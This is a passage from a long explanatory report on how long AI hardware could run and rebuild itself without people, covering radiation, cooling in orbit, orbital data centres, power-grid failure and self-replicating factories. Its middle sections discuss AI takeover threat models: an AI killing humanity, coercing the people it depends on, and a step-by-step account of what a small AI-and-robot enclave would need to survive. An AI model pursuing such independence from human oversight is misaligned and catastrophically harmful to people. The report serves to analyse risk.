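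*AGI and Lock-in* suggests spreading the resources needed for rebuilding over many places, like the copies of the data. That would help with a restart, but nobody has shown how large a store it would take to rebuild a chip industry. The paper also acknowledges that an object much larger than the one that hit 66 million years ago could melt the Earth's surface, which would destroy the store, though such impacts are extremely rare.

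The paper cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of ending humanity or permanently wrecking its civilisation, which is about one in a million a year. An AI civilisation that didn't depend on people could avoid the part of this risk that comes from pandemics, because pathogens don't infect machines.

### A brighter Sun

The Sun grows about 1% brighter every hundred million years. As the Earth warms, rain and rock remove carbon dioxide from the air faster, until plants have too little for photosynthesis. Later the oceans start to evaporate. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that all eukaryotes (the group that includes plants, animals and fungi) will die out in one to two billion years, and that the Sun will swallow the Earth in seven to eight billion. Microbes in cool refuges might last longer than other life, perhaps for nearly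 three billion years.

Machines that stayed on the Earth would also overheat in the end. The extra heat would make them harder to cool, which is why Lovelock expected machines to protect the living things that keep the planet cool. But they would have a billion years to leave, and *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a few million would be more than enough to reach other solar systems. A civilisation could also try to shade the Earth. People could leave too, if they took air, water and food with them. The brightening Sun therefore sets a limit for anything that can't leave, which includes most organisms unless they have help.

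### Radiation that accumulates

Away from Earth, radiation flips bits and also does slow damage. Total ionising dose is the energy a material has absorbed from radiation per kilogram, measured in grays (joules per kilogram). A dose of 4 grays would warm a human body by only about a thousandth of a degree, but it would kill around half the people who received it all at once and had no medical treatment.

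In a chip, radiation knocks electrons loose inside the insulating layers. Many of the electrons escape, but the positive charges they leave behind stay trapped and act like a small constant voltage on the transistor. Enough trapped charge makes the transistor leak current when it should be off. Some of the charge escapes over time, faster when the chip is warm. NASA relied partly on this recovery when it launched the Europa Clipper probe towards Jupiter in 2024, after discovering that some of the probe's transistors tolerated less radiation than expected. Radiation also pushes atoms out of place in the silicon, which gradually reduces the power solar panels produce.

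Shielding stops the slower particles. A square metre of aluminium 10 millimetres thick weighs 27 kilograms, while the column of air above each square metre of the Earth weighs about ten tonnes. Adding more metal helps less and less, because the fastest particles pass through it and some release showers of new particles.

Manufacturers can also harden the chip itself, for example by changing its insulation and transistor layout. Texas Instruments' *F28377D-SEP Total Ionizing Dose (TID) Report* (2025) records that 20 space-grade microcontrollers passed at 300 grays. The RAD750, the processor in NASA's Curiosity rover, tolerates 2,000 to 10,000 grays, depending on the version, but it is based on a 1997 design and runs at 200 megahertz or less. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules out hardened chips for affordable AI in orbit because they cost more, perform worse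 and lag several generations behind. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends hardened parts for functions that must not fail and ordinary chips for heavy computation, where other parts can check their results.

### How an ordinary AI chip copes with radiation

Google tested one of its unhardened AI chips, the Trillium TPU, for use in space by exposing the chip and its host server to a proton beam (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*). The researchers estimated that a chip in their chosen orbit, behind the equivalent of 10 millimetres of aluminium, would absorb 1.5 grays a year, or 7.5 grays in a five-year mission.

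The TPU's memory began to behave irregularly at 20 grays. All the other tests ran correctly up to 150 grays, the highest dose tested, and the accumulated dose caused no permanent failure. At the dose rate in orbit, 20 grays would take about 13 years to accumulate and 150 grays would take a century. But only one chip received the highest dose, and the beam delivered it much faster than space would. The test also left out ordinary wear, so it doesn't show that a TPU could work in orbit for a century.

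Silent errors were a bigger problem than lasting damage. The chip produced one about every 0.17 grays, which would mean about nine a year in orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider this rate acceptable for answering questions, where it would spoil about one answer in three million. It is a bigger problem for training, because 10,000 chips training one model together would produce a silent error about every six minutes. Google estimates one every week or two for Gemini on the ground. The test results also imply that each host server would crash about once every 17 months.

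### Cooling without air

Space is cold, but a vacuum carries no heat away from a surface by contact. A satellite can get rid of heat for good only by radiating it. The power that a surface radiates per square metre is:

P/A = ε × σ × T⁴

Here ε measures how well the surface radiates, from 0 to 1, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and T is the temperature in kelvin. A good radiator at 60°C emits about 630 watts per square metre from each side. A one-megawatt data centre would need about 800 square metres of two-sided panel at that temperature, and more if sunlight or warmth from the Earth fell on it.

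Hotter panels can be smaller because they emit more heat for their size. Raising a panel's temperature from 55°C to 85°C increases the heat it emits by about 40%, but if the chips warmed by the same amount, they would age about eight times as fast, by the Arrhenius law. *Space-CIM* (2026) instead presents a chip design meant to suit satellites that can't get rid of much heat.

Temperature changes in orbit also strain solder. A satellite that passes through the Earth's shadow on every circuit warms and cools about 5,500 times a year. Google plans to use an orbit that follows the line between day and night, where satellites are in sunlight almost all the time. A solar panel there can collect up to eight times as much energy in a year as one on the ground at a middle latitude, which is the main reason for putting computers in space.

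### Voyager's half-century

The best evidence that electronics can last in space comes from NASA's two Voyager probes, which left Earth in 1977 and still send back data. Each draws power from decaying plutonium. According to *What's next for NASA interstellar Voyager 1 probe after passing 1 light-day*, the supply was 470 watts at launch and falls by 4 watts a year, and the remaining margin is "very thin".

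NASA has switched off most of the Voyager probes' instruments to save power. In 2026 it turned off three devices on each probe and turned on others that use less power, first on Voyager 2 in July and then on Voyager 1 in September. According to Down To Earth's *Endless voyage* (2026), the change saved nearly 10 watts. It left two instruments working on Voyager 1 and three on Voyager 2. Voyager 1 stopped responding for about 48 hours in October, and NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) reports that it recovered.

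Engineers have even worked around a permanent hardware failure. In November 2023, a memory chip on Voyager 1 failed and the probe began sending unreadable data. The lost memory held part of a program, and no other free space was large enough to store that code in one piece. The engineers split the code, stored the parts in different places and corrected every reference to them. The probe began sending readable data again five months after the failure.

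The Voyagers show that chips can work for 49 years without physical maintenance, despite radiation and cold. But their computers are extremely simple, with large 1970s transistors and less memory than a small photo file needs. At launch, neither probe had enough power to run one H100. Voyager 1 had spare memory and backup parts, but people on Earth had to work out what had gone wrong and send the repairs. Since 18 November 2026, a command has taken over 24 hours to reach the probe.

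### Orbital data centres in late 2026

So far, AI chips have been used in orbit only in single demonstrations. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched an H100 in late 2025 and used it to run a small language model and train another. The company raised $250 million in August 2026. However, Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, says Starcloud will have trouble booking launches once SpaceX retires its Falcon 9 rocket in 2028.

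Google's prototype Project Suncatcher satellite launched on 1 October 2026. The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space* reports that it carries four TPUs and solar panels rated at about one kilowatt. Four weeks later, it answered its first prompt with a haiku. *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) describes the haiku as the first AI response from a data-centre-class TPU in orbit.

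Google's Suncatcher satellite can't compute continuously. The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026) says it can run one TPU at a time, for about 20 minutes, because the chip needs so much power. Information Age's *Pings in space* says the satellite pauses every 15 minutes because of heat. According to that article, a TPU produces over 100,000 watts of heat per square metre, while the radiators release around 300. Both limits may apply, but the satellite has shown only that the chip works for short periods. Google still has to test the chip under heat and radiation in orbit, and plans to launch two linked satellites in 2027.

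SpaceX's plan is much larger. On 25 November 2026, American regulators allowed the company to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, called Starmind. The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit at altitudes of 500 to about 1,000 kilometres, according to Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that objectors included Amazon's satellite business and the American Astronomical Society, and that concerns included collisions and failed disposal. Six days after the approval, Nvidia announced a server rack for these satellites that has 72 GPUs and some radiation tolerance. SpaceX expects to launch the first satellite in 2027, according to *The heart of Starmind*.

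Even with a permit, a working fleet is still a long way off. SpaceX aims to launch 30 times a day by 2030, but its record is 165 launches in a year. Cost is the other obstacle. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that if the launch price fell to $200 per kilogram, launching the equipment would cost roughly as much as a ground data centre's electricity. They think that price is possible by about 2035. The Free Press Journal puts current prices at $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram.

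### Circuits for Venus

The surface of Venus is about 460°C, hot enough to melt lead, and the air pressure is more than 90 times Earth's. The Soviet lander Venera 13 lasted just over two hours there in 1982, one of the longest times for any lander on Venus.

Ordinary silicon fails in such heat even before it melts or burns. A transistor works by controlling where current can flow, but heat shakes electrons loose everywhere in the material. Their number is roughly proportional to:

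e^(−E_g/2kT)

E_g is the band gap, the energy needed to free an electron. It is about 1.1 electronvolts in silicon and 3.3 in silicon carbide. At 460°C, silicon carbide therefore has tens of millions of times fewer stray electrons than silicon, so its transistors can still switch off.

In 2016 a NASA team led by Philip Neudeck ran silicon-carbide circuits for 521 hours (almost 22 days) in a chamber that reproduced the temperature, pressure and gases of Venus. Later circuits from the same laboratory ran for a year in a 500°C oven. They had fewer than 200 transistors each, whereas an H100 AI chip has 80 billion. Such circuits could operate a thermometer or a radio on Venus, but software intelligence would need hundreds of millions of times as many transistors.

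### What chips and organisms can withstand

The table compares chips with people and with the hardiest known organisms. Its figures for organisms combine records from different species, so no single microbe has all these abilities. A dormant organism can survive but can't grow or reproduce until conditions improve.

| | Radiation dose | Temperature | Vacuum | Water and air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
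| Ordinary AI chip, running | Memory errors at 20 grays, otherwise works at 150 (Google's TPU) | About 0 to 100°C | Works if a radiator removes the heat | Needs neither, but most cooling on Earth uses them |
| Hardened chip, running | 300 to 10,000 grays | About −55 to 125°C | Works if a radiator removes the heat | Needs neither |
| Human | About 4 grays kills half | Body must stay near 37°C | Unconscious in about 15 seconds | Needs both |
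| Toughest organisms, active | About 5,000 grays with little loss | Growth from about −15 to 122°C | No known growth | Need liquid water, but many need no air |
| Toughest organisms, dormant | Up to 140,000 grays when dried and frozen | Near absolute zero to over 100°C for a short time | Years, if shaded from ultraviolet light | Need neither until they revive |

*Deinococcus radiodurans*, a bacterium that can rebuild its DNA after radiation has broken it into hundreds of pieces, holds the records for radiation tolerance. It tolerates far more radiation than Google's TPU and about as much as a good hardened chip. By these measures, machines are tougher than people but not tougher than bacteria.

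Chips have one clear advantage over every organism in the table: they can work in a vacuum. Bacterial spores survived almost six years in orbit on a NASA satellite in the 1980s, but they were dormant. A computer in the same place can calculate, steer a spacecraft or control a robot.

### Working in a place and rebuilding there

A bacterium in a hot spring reproduces at the spring's temperature, using the water and minerals around it. Chips, however, can work in places where nobody could make them. A TPU runs in orbit, but making one requires very pure water, hundreds of chemicals and almost dust-free air, because a speck of dust that would not harm a finished chip can ruin one during manufacture. The temperature inside the most precise manufacturing machines must also stay constant to within a small fraction of a degree.

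Whether a machine population survives therefore depends on the most delicate step in its industry, as well as on how tough its chips are. On Earth today, heat, floods and ash favour life because they stop data centres, which only people can repair, while most organisms carry on. A few years of darkness would favour machines over people and plants, but only if the machines already ran their own industry. Deep in warm, wet rock, microbes have the advantage because they already reproduce there and no machine does.

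Machines are better suited than organisms to working in space, but neither can yet rebuild itself there. Starting to rebuild would probably be easier for machines, because a robot needs power and a way to lose heat, while a person in orbit needs oxygen, water and food every day. A factory on the Moon could also make its own clean room, much as a space station makes its own air, though it would have to produce or import everything that went into the chips. A self-replicating factory would let machines rebuild wherever they can work, but nobody has built one.

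Until someone does, computers in orbit will last only as long as their parts keep working or launches from Earth continue. If each Starmind satellite worked for five years, as Google assumes for its own design, a fleet of a million would need about 550 replacements a day.

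## How long would AI run if people stopped maintaining it?

People rarely repair computers in orbit, but they maintain those on the ground every day. To see how much that work matters, suppose everyone disappeared today and left every machine switched on. Chatbots would finish answering their last questions within seconds or minutes. Training runs and software agents would continue until something stopped them, most likely a power cut.

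### The first day

A power grid stores very little energy, so its generators have to match demand constantly. If they supply too little, they slow down, and the frequency of the current falls. If the frequency falls too far, generators disconnect to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) describes how Texas couldn't generate enough power during a winter storm in February 2021, so operators had to disconnect customers. The grid came within about five minutes of a total collapse. Automatic controls make small corrections every few seconds, but people keep the generators supplied with fuel and deal with emergencies like this one.

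The most detailed estimate of how long a grid would run unattended comes from Una, a power engineer who answered a reader's half-joking question in about 2004. *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* covers the main types of power station in the United States and Canada. At a coal plant, bulldozers push coal onto a conveyor, and the bunkers inside hold enough to last about 8 to 24 hours. Operators also have to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours. Una thought that many coal plants would shut down automatically within 12 to 18 hours.

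Gas turbines need less attention. Una once worked at a plant where they ran for three days at a time with almost no help. But gas plants store little or no fuel, and experts told Una that most pipelines would keep their pressure for only one to three days. Hydroelectric dams would run longest, because they have few controls and weeks or months of water behind them.

Nuclear plants often carry enough fuel for 500 days, but two operators guessed that a modern one might run unattended for only a few days to a week. Una's example of a Canadian reactor that went over 700 days between refuellings is a mistake, since reactors of that type take in fresh fuel while running and would lose power within about a week without it. Most reactors also shut down automatically when the grid around them fails. Their fuel continues to give off heat, so diesel generators have to run the cooling pumps. American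 plants keep about a week's diesel. Once that ran out, some reactors would probably melt down, as three did at Fukushima in 2011 within four days of losing power. The fallout would seldom harm chips outside the plant, because chips can tolerate much more radiation than people can.

Una guessed that, across the whole system, scattered blackouts would begin within 4 to 6 hours and almost everywhere would be dark within 24. Failures spread quickly when nobody contains them. In the blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants shut down within a few hours, even though operators were trying to save the grid. The operators isolated a large area of western New York that still had power, and later used it to restart the rest.

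National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also says that fossil-fuel plants would shut down within 24 hours, but it gives no source. Since Una wrote, coal's share of American electricity has fallen from about half to about a sixth, and gas, wind and solar have grown. The grid might therefore last a day or two longer now, but there is little reason to expect it to last months.

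Wind turbines and solar panels need no fuel deliveries, but most large solar farms and household systems synchronize with the grid's current and switch off when it disappears. A solar farm whose panels could work for 30 years might therefore stop on the first day without maintenance.

With some warning, people could keep parts of the grid going much longer. Una suggests splitting it into islands, cutting off whole areas and disabling nonessential alarms. Coal plants typically had 45 to 60 days of fuel on site, which could last six months or more at reduced power. An AI with access to the grid's controls might take some of these measures, but it would still need something to drive the bulldozers that move the coal.

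### Backup power, cooling and networks

Most data centres have diesel generators, as Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) notes. Microsoft's *Datacenter fuel safety and sustainability fact sheet* (2022) describes a typical arrangement in which batteries cover short interruptions, then generators start up, with enough fuel on site for up to 48 hours.

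The generators would probably outlast their fuel. Marqusee and Stringer (2023), in *Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Reliability for Backup Electric Power Systems*, recommend assuming a mean time to failure of 1,100 hours for a diesel generator and a 99.5% chance that it is available when the grid fails. Its chance of running for 48 hours is then:

0.995 × e^(−48/1,100) ≈ 95%

With unlimited fuel, a backup diesel generator would have about a 73% chance of running for two weeks. *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators* puts the chance at 80% for a well-maintained one, and reports that maintenance can change some reliability figures more than tenfold.

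| Equipment | How long it might run unattended | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Coal plant | 12–18 hours in many cases | Una's estimate from experience |
| Gas plant | 1–3 days | Experts' guess about pipeline pressure |
| Nuclear plant | A few days to a week, if the grid holds | Two operators' guess |
| Hydroelectric dam | Days or weeks | Una's estimate |
| Most of the North American grid | Under 24 hours | Una's guess |
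| Data-centre diesel | Up to 48 hours | Size of Microsoft's fuel stores |
| Wind turbine | 10 months on average | Failure records of maintained turbines |
| Solar system with one central inverter | 18 months on average | Estimate from the failure rates of its parts |

The wind and solar figures are mean times to failure from Marqusee and Stringer, who meant them for outages of up to two weeks at well-maintained sites. The figures are probably too optimistic for equipment that nobody visits.

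A data centre could make its diesel last longer by doing less work. Microsoft has a separate tank for each generator, so an AI that controlled the building could use one group of generators after another. If it ran only a tenth of the servers at a time, 48 hours of fuel might last nearly three weeks. Some new AI data centres have their own gas turbines instead, but those would stop when the pipeline lost pressure.

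Cooling might fail before the diesel ran out. A 100-megawatt data centre cooled entirely by evaporation would need about 7,000 tonnes of water for two days, or nearly three Olympic swimming pools. Few sites store that much, and the public supply depends on electric pumps. A design that recirculates its water and blows air over radiators wouldn't have this problem. If cooling failed, the chips would shut down automatically within minutes, mostly undamaged.

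Networks would break up over roughly the same period. Mobile phone masts typically have a few hours of battery power, and larger network hubs have generators with fuel for one to several days, though these rough figures vary a lot between companies. Copies of an AI in different cities would probably lose contact within a week, and any copy still running could then use only the data it had nearby.

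Broken chips would hardly matter at this stage. At the rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would have about 140 interruptions in three days, and a restart could fix most of them.

### A data centre, a solar computer and a drive in a box

The data centre would most likely stop about three days after the disappearance, after running for one day on the grid and two on diesel. A small computer with its own solar panels could last much longer. If a computer with one GPU used one kilowatt, ten 500-watt panels in a sunny place would supply that much on average, with a battery to cover the nights.

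pv magazine's *Solar-plus-storage outperforms diesel in US military survival analysis* (2023) reports that solar panels with 14 days of storage have a better than 95% chance of getting through a two-week outage. Years are harder. With a mean time to failure of 18 months, about half of all such systems would still have power after one year, and only 4% after five. Marqusee and Stringer give a far longer mean time, up to 34 years, for systems with several inverters (the devices that convert a panel's current into the kind that most equipment uses), but inverters often wear out in 10 to 15 years. A simple computer with no inverter or fan would have fewer parts to fail. NASA's Opportunity rover worked on Mars for 14 years without a physical repair, though people on Earth told it what to do.

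Switched-off storage needs no power, so it would last longest, but its data would be useful only if a working computer later read it.

| Time | Large data centre | Small solar-powered computer | Switched-off storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Runs, at first on the grid | Runs | Unchanged |
| Weeks | Off, with most chips undamaged | Probably runs | Unchanged |
| Years | Leaks and damp damage some equipment | More likely than not to fail within a few years | Worn flash drives may lose data, most disks and tapes still readable |
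| Decades | Many roofs fail, but chips in dry places may still work | Panels still give most of their power, but the battery and computer have probably failed | Some tapes readable, glass almost unchanged |

The entries for years and decades are rough judgements, because nobody has abandoned a modern data centre for 30 years and then tried to restart it.

### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

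Heninger wrote his essay for AI Impacts in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could cause human extinction. In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. Heninger argues that an AI that killed everyone this way in something like today's society would probably be committing suicide.

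His argument rests on the power grid, the short life of GPUs and the unwritten know-how needed to replace them. People run the power stations and make the many spare parts the stations need, and killing the engineers would destroy much of the knowledge of how to make chips.

Heninger accepts that an AI might learn these skills for itself, but thinks it would be risking its future on abilities it had never tested. Better robots would reduce the risk without removing it. He points out that most people have hands that could do an electrician's job, but they still have to learn the trade.

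An AI could first practise doing without people, but building chips or running a private power grid is much easier to notice than a hidden plan, so people would have a chance to stop it. Heninger adds that people might ask an AI to show it can reproduce itself, for example by designing self-replicating space probes, and he considers such a request obviously dangerous.

An AI could also persuade or force the people it depends on to work for it until it no longer needed them. Heninger thinks this is possible but hard, because these people are spread across many countries and organisations, and the AI would need all of them to cooperate.

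These answers assume that the AI wants to survive. Heninger thinks it would if it had long-term goals, because it couldn't pursue them after breaking down. He thinks an AI without such goals would have less reason to seek power, but he doesn't rule out a murder-suicide. His argument gives an AI a motive not to kill everyone too early, but only if the AI understands its situation and cares about surviving.

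A reader replying to Heninger's LessWrong essay, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, suggested that an AI could seize enough computing, communications and power to wreck society, then have nobody left to maintain it. Another reader objected that any AI able to kill everyone at once would probably have secured its independence already. That may be true of a very capable AI, but destroying a system can take much less skill than replacing it.

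### Two robots and a solar panel

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes a scenario in which the AI doesn't need the grid. Everyone dies at once, leaving an AI as clever as John von Neumann running on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Each time the robots salvage another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots can build more robots from salvaged parts. Byrnes expects the panels to last 30 years and thinks that GPUs could last for decades if the AI kept them cool and free of dust. The AI would need a long time to get a chip industry running, but he sees no reason why it would have to hurry.

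A critic replied that grids would collapse within days and generators would break within weeks or months. The critic's evidence was two Reddit threads, though Una's estimates support the claim about the grid. But Byrnes had included the solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need the grid. The critic had missed this, and then agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains "painfully and slowly". Byrnes acknowledged that household solar systems often switch off when the grid fails, but he thought a good engineer could get around this with car batteries, wire and the electronics already attached to the panels.

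The remaining disagreement is about how many chips the AI would need to think, what its robots could do, and how long the salvaged chips would last.

Byrnes expects a future AI to match a person using about one chip. Others assume that controlling a single robot would take 10,000 GPUs. Those GPUs would need about 13 megawatts, or some 130,000 solar panels, far too many for two robots to install and keep clean. Today's models fall in between. A model with two trillion parameters would need about 50 H100s just to hold its weights at two bytes per parameter, and around 640 panels to power them. A few robots might manage that if they could move the equipment and had a dry building nearby.

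The robots are a weaker part of the plan. Byrnes notes that cheap robots without fingers can already make coffee and cook a meal when a person controls them. Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss robots' limits in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, thinks robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies. Lee is more worried about their hands and reliability. He says a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is little use to a business, but accepts that an AI needing only a thousand robots could constantly repair or replace them.

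In a simple model, adding a few robots greatly extends how long a group can keep itself running. Suppose each robot works for a week on average before it breaks, and any working robot can fix a broken one in about a day. Two robots would last only five weeks on average before both were broken at once. Five would last about three and a half years, and ten would last over 2,000 years. This assumes that they break down independently, never run out of parts and repair each other perfectly. Some critics doubt the last assumption, because a robot built from scrap might be less precise than the robot that built it.

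A small group wouldn't run out of chips soon. Byrnes guesses that data centres contain hundreds of millions of GPUs. That is probably too high for AI chips alone, but even a thousandth as many would be plenty. Fifty running chips with a mean life of six years would use up only eight or nine spares a year. Age and damp would ruin the unused chips long before the group had gone through 100,000. The AI therefore has decades, or perhaps longer with very careful storage.

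The outcome then depends on how long rebuilding would take. The critic guesses at least 300 to 3,000 years. If that is right, the AI would almost certainly fail, since nobody has shown that modern chips can survive in storage for centuries. If rebuilding takes 30 years, Byrnes could be right. Neither figure comes from a detailed plan. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. A handful of robots would be a far smaller workforce, though Cotra expects future AI to learn faster by experiment and thinks it may already have trained on much of the missing know-how.

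### What a small enclave would have to achieve

An enclave of a few computers and robots would have to start work almost immediately. Lee describes robots that run for only an hour or two on a charge, so the enclave would need to wire solar panels and batteries together before the grid failed. It would also have a few days to download repair manuals, chip designs and textbooks. After that, it could still salvage other people's drives, but it would have to find ones that held the files it needed.

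Over the next few weeks, the enclave would benefit most from adding robots. Going from two to ten would remove most of the risk that one unlucky day would stop everything. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests that AIs with no people to help them could also shrink their models so that more copies fit on the same hardware. If the enclave were short of electricity, this might be easier than collecting more solar panels.

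It would then have a few years to move chips, drives and power equipment out of abandoned buildings before rain and damp reached them, and to recopy fading data from flash drives. Splitting the stores between several sites would keep a single fire or flood from destroying them all.

Salvage would postpone the need for new parts but not remove it. Within 10 to 20 years, most of the lithium batteries would have lost much of their capacity, even unused ones. Motors, bearings and seals would also be wearing out or drying up. The enclave would therefore have to learn to make simple batteries, wire, lubricants and metal parts, and the tools to make them, while its salvaged computers still worked.

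Making chips would be the last and hardest step. The enclave's first chips could probably control a motor or charge a battery, but they would be millions of times too simple to run the AI. The enclave could use them for simple jobs and save its best salvaged chips to run the AI. To survive indefinitely, it would have to keep improving its own chips until they could run the AI too, before the last of the old ones failed.

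## Could machines make and repair all their own hardware?

An enclave living on salvage would have to make its own chips before the last good ones failed. It would also have to make the chipmaking machines and their spare parts. Engineers who design self-replicating factories call this the problem of closure. A production system's closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy and know-how that it supplies itself.

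### Four kinds of closure

A factory has closure of parts if it can make every component it contains. It has closure of materials if it can extract every chemical element in those parts from ground it can reach. Closure of energy means its own power supply can run everything, including building more power supplies. Closure of know-how means it never needs outside help to control a process or solve a problem. Freitas and Zachary (1981), writing up work from a NASA study, note that a factory with full closure still takes in sunlight and ore, but gathers them itself.

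To make and repair all its own hardware, a factory must be able to make every part, in large enough numbers and fast enough. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) checks a factory against all three requirements.

Filling one gap can open others. A factory that can't grind lenses can add a grinding machine, but that machine contains a motor and an abrasive that the factory may not make either. Suppose each kind of part requires, on average, m further kinds that aren't on the list yet. A factory that starts with K kinds of part then ends up needing:

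K × (1 + m + m² + m³ + …) = K/(1 − m)

If K is 10,000, the list ends at 20,000 kinds of part when m is 0.5 and at a million when m is 0.99. Freitas and Zachary point out that the list never ends if m is 1 or more. They add that human industry as a whole has closure of parts, because it makes all its own machines. It is still not known how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

### Production has to keep up with loss

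To keep N machines with a mean life of L years in service, yearly production, P, has to at least match the yearly loss:

P ≥ N/L

A million accelerators (GPUs and similar AI chips) with a mean life of six years therefore need about 167,000 replacements a year, or around 460 a day. If the factories could make only 100,000 a year, the population would shrink to 600,000 and hold steady, because by then only 100,000 would fail each year. The population would die out only if production kept falling. That could easily happen, because the robots, pumps and furnaces in the factories also wear out, and a shortage of any essential equipment would reduce production of everything else.

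A factory can have very high closure and still fail this test. Suppose a 100-tonne factory makes 99% of its own mass and builds a copy of itself in a year. The other 1% is imported parts, so each copy uses one tonne of them, and the factory starts with ten tonnes. After three years there are eight factories and three tonnes left. They can build only three more copies, so growth stops in the fourth year at 11 factories.

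A stock a thousand times larger would last only until the fourteenth year, because the number of factories doubles every year. Once the stock is gone, the imported parts in the existing factories cannot be replaced as they wear out, and the number of factories falls to zero.

### A machine that copies itself

Some people have argued that no machine could copy itself, even in principle, because it would need a description of itself to build the copy. That description would be part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of itself, and so on forever.

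Von Neumann found a way round this in the 1940s. He imagined a machine surrounded by loose spare parts, with its instructions on a tape. The machine picks up a part, checks whether it matches the instructions, and throws it back if it doesn't. Once it has built a new body, it copies the tape, gives the copy to the new machine and switches it on. The tape only has to describe the body, because the machine can copy the tape without a description of it. Cells use DNA in two similar ways, reading it to build proteins and copying it when they divide.

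Von Neumann only sketched this version. His mathematical proof was about patterns on an endless grid, in which each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. The proof shows that self-copying is logically possible, but it has little bearing on closure, because both versions assume that the building blocks already exist.

He also knew that the problem is trivial if the supplied parts are complete enough. NASA's team gives the example of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. A claim that a machine can replicate itself therefore means little unless we know what parts the machine starts with.

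### NASA's lunar factory

The most detailed early attempt to design a self-replicating system that starts with raw soil came out of a ten-week NASA study in summer 1980. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) recounts that the study's leaders meant to avoid full self-replication because it was too controversial. But NASA's head, Robert Frosch, insisted that somebody examine it, and four participants formed their own team.

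Machinery that could copy itself was attractive because it would grow exponentially. An earlier group had calculated that 100 tonnes of ordinary machinery on the Moon would take 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of solar cells, while self-copying machinery would take less than 20 years.

The team's factory would begin as a 100-tonne "seed". Robots would melt lunar soil into paving slabs, dig up more soil around the edge, and deliver it to a chemical plant that extracted the useful elements. Other machines would cast and cut parts, and assembly robots would put them together under a roof of solar panels. After a year of setup, the factory would make 100 tonnes of its own components a year, using about 1.7 megawatts. Freitas and Zachary estimate that a complete description of the factory would take 272 gigabits, or 34 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick today. They describe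 the numbers as crude estimates.

For closure of materials, the team calculated how much soil the factory would have to process. For each element, the kilograms of soil needed per kilogram of finished machine are:

R = O/(E × I)

O is the element's share of the machine, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 0.93. Lunar soil is about 13% iron, so a machine that is half iron needs about four kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine to supply the iron. Copper makes up 14 parts per million of the soil, so a machine that is 1% copper needs about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine to supply the copper.

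The last few per cent of closure therefore require the most soil. In all the cases the team considered, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil were enough for over 90% closure. Full closure took 45 kilograms for a factory designed around 18 elements, and nearly 3,000 for one using the 84 elements of American industry. A sensible designer would wire the factory with aluminium, because it is thousands of times more common in lunar soil than copper.

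These percentages measure only whether the factory could obtain the right atoms, not whether it could turn silicon into a working computer. Freitas and Zachary describe the casting and cutting machinery but leave chip-making to a separate paper. They also cite earlier studies of non-replicating space factories, which put closure at 90–96%. The missing 4–10% might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Engineers call such imports "vitamin parts" because the factory needs only small amounts but can't do without them.

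The team concluded that full closure was possible in principle but partial closure might be more practical in the near term. It proposed a plan, which NASA never funded, to start with a robot that could assemble another from ready-made modules. Later versions would assemble robots from individual chips, motors and gears, and eventually build the machines that make those parts.

### Later designs still import the chips

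In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) designed a 70-kilogram spacecraft that would mine asteroids and print copies of its own mechanical parts. It could make 47 kilograms of each copy. The other 23 kilograms, including the computers, sensors, solar cells and most of the wiring, would come from Earth. A first probe that carried 230 kilograms of these parts could therefore have at most ten descendants, however much metal they found.

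Borgue and Hein say that a probe could in theory make all its own parts. But printers that can make electronics are large and complex, and the probe would have to copy those too. They think their design, a probe that makes only some of its parts, would still be worthwhile for missions that need more than about a dozen probes.

Other designers have tried to avoid chips altogether. *Self Replicating Machines on the Moon* hypothesizes that printing in plastic, metal, glass and ceramic could be used to build anything. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada who works on lunar self-replication, has suggested replacing transistors with vacuum tubes, which are much easier to make. Tubes might control a digger, but a large AI would need far too many of them. The ENIAC computer of 1945 had about 18,000 tubes and weighed 27 tonnes. At the same weight per tube, a machine with as many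 tubes as an H100 chip has transistors would weigh about 120 million tonnes.

Measuring closure by weight makes leaving out the chips seem minor. The main chip in an H100 contains only about 1.5 grams of silicon, so a year's supply of 167,000 would weigh around 250 kilograms, not counting memory and packaging. That makes chips ideal for a space agency to import, but a self-sufficient AI would have nobody to import them from.

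### From quartz to accelerator

A finished accelerator passes through at least six industries, and some of their most important steps depend on very few suppliers.

| Stage | What happens | Where production is concentrated |
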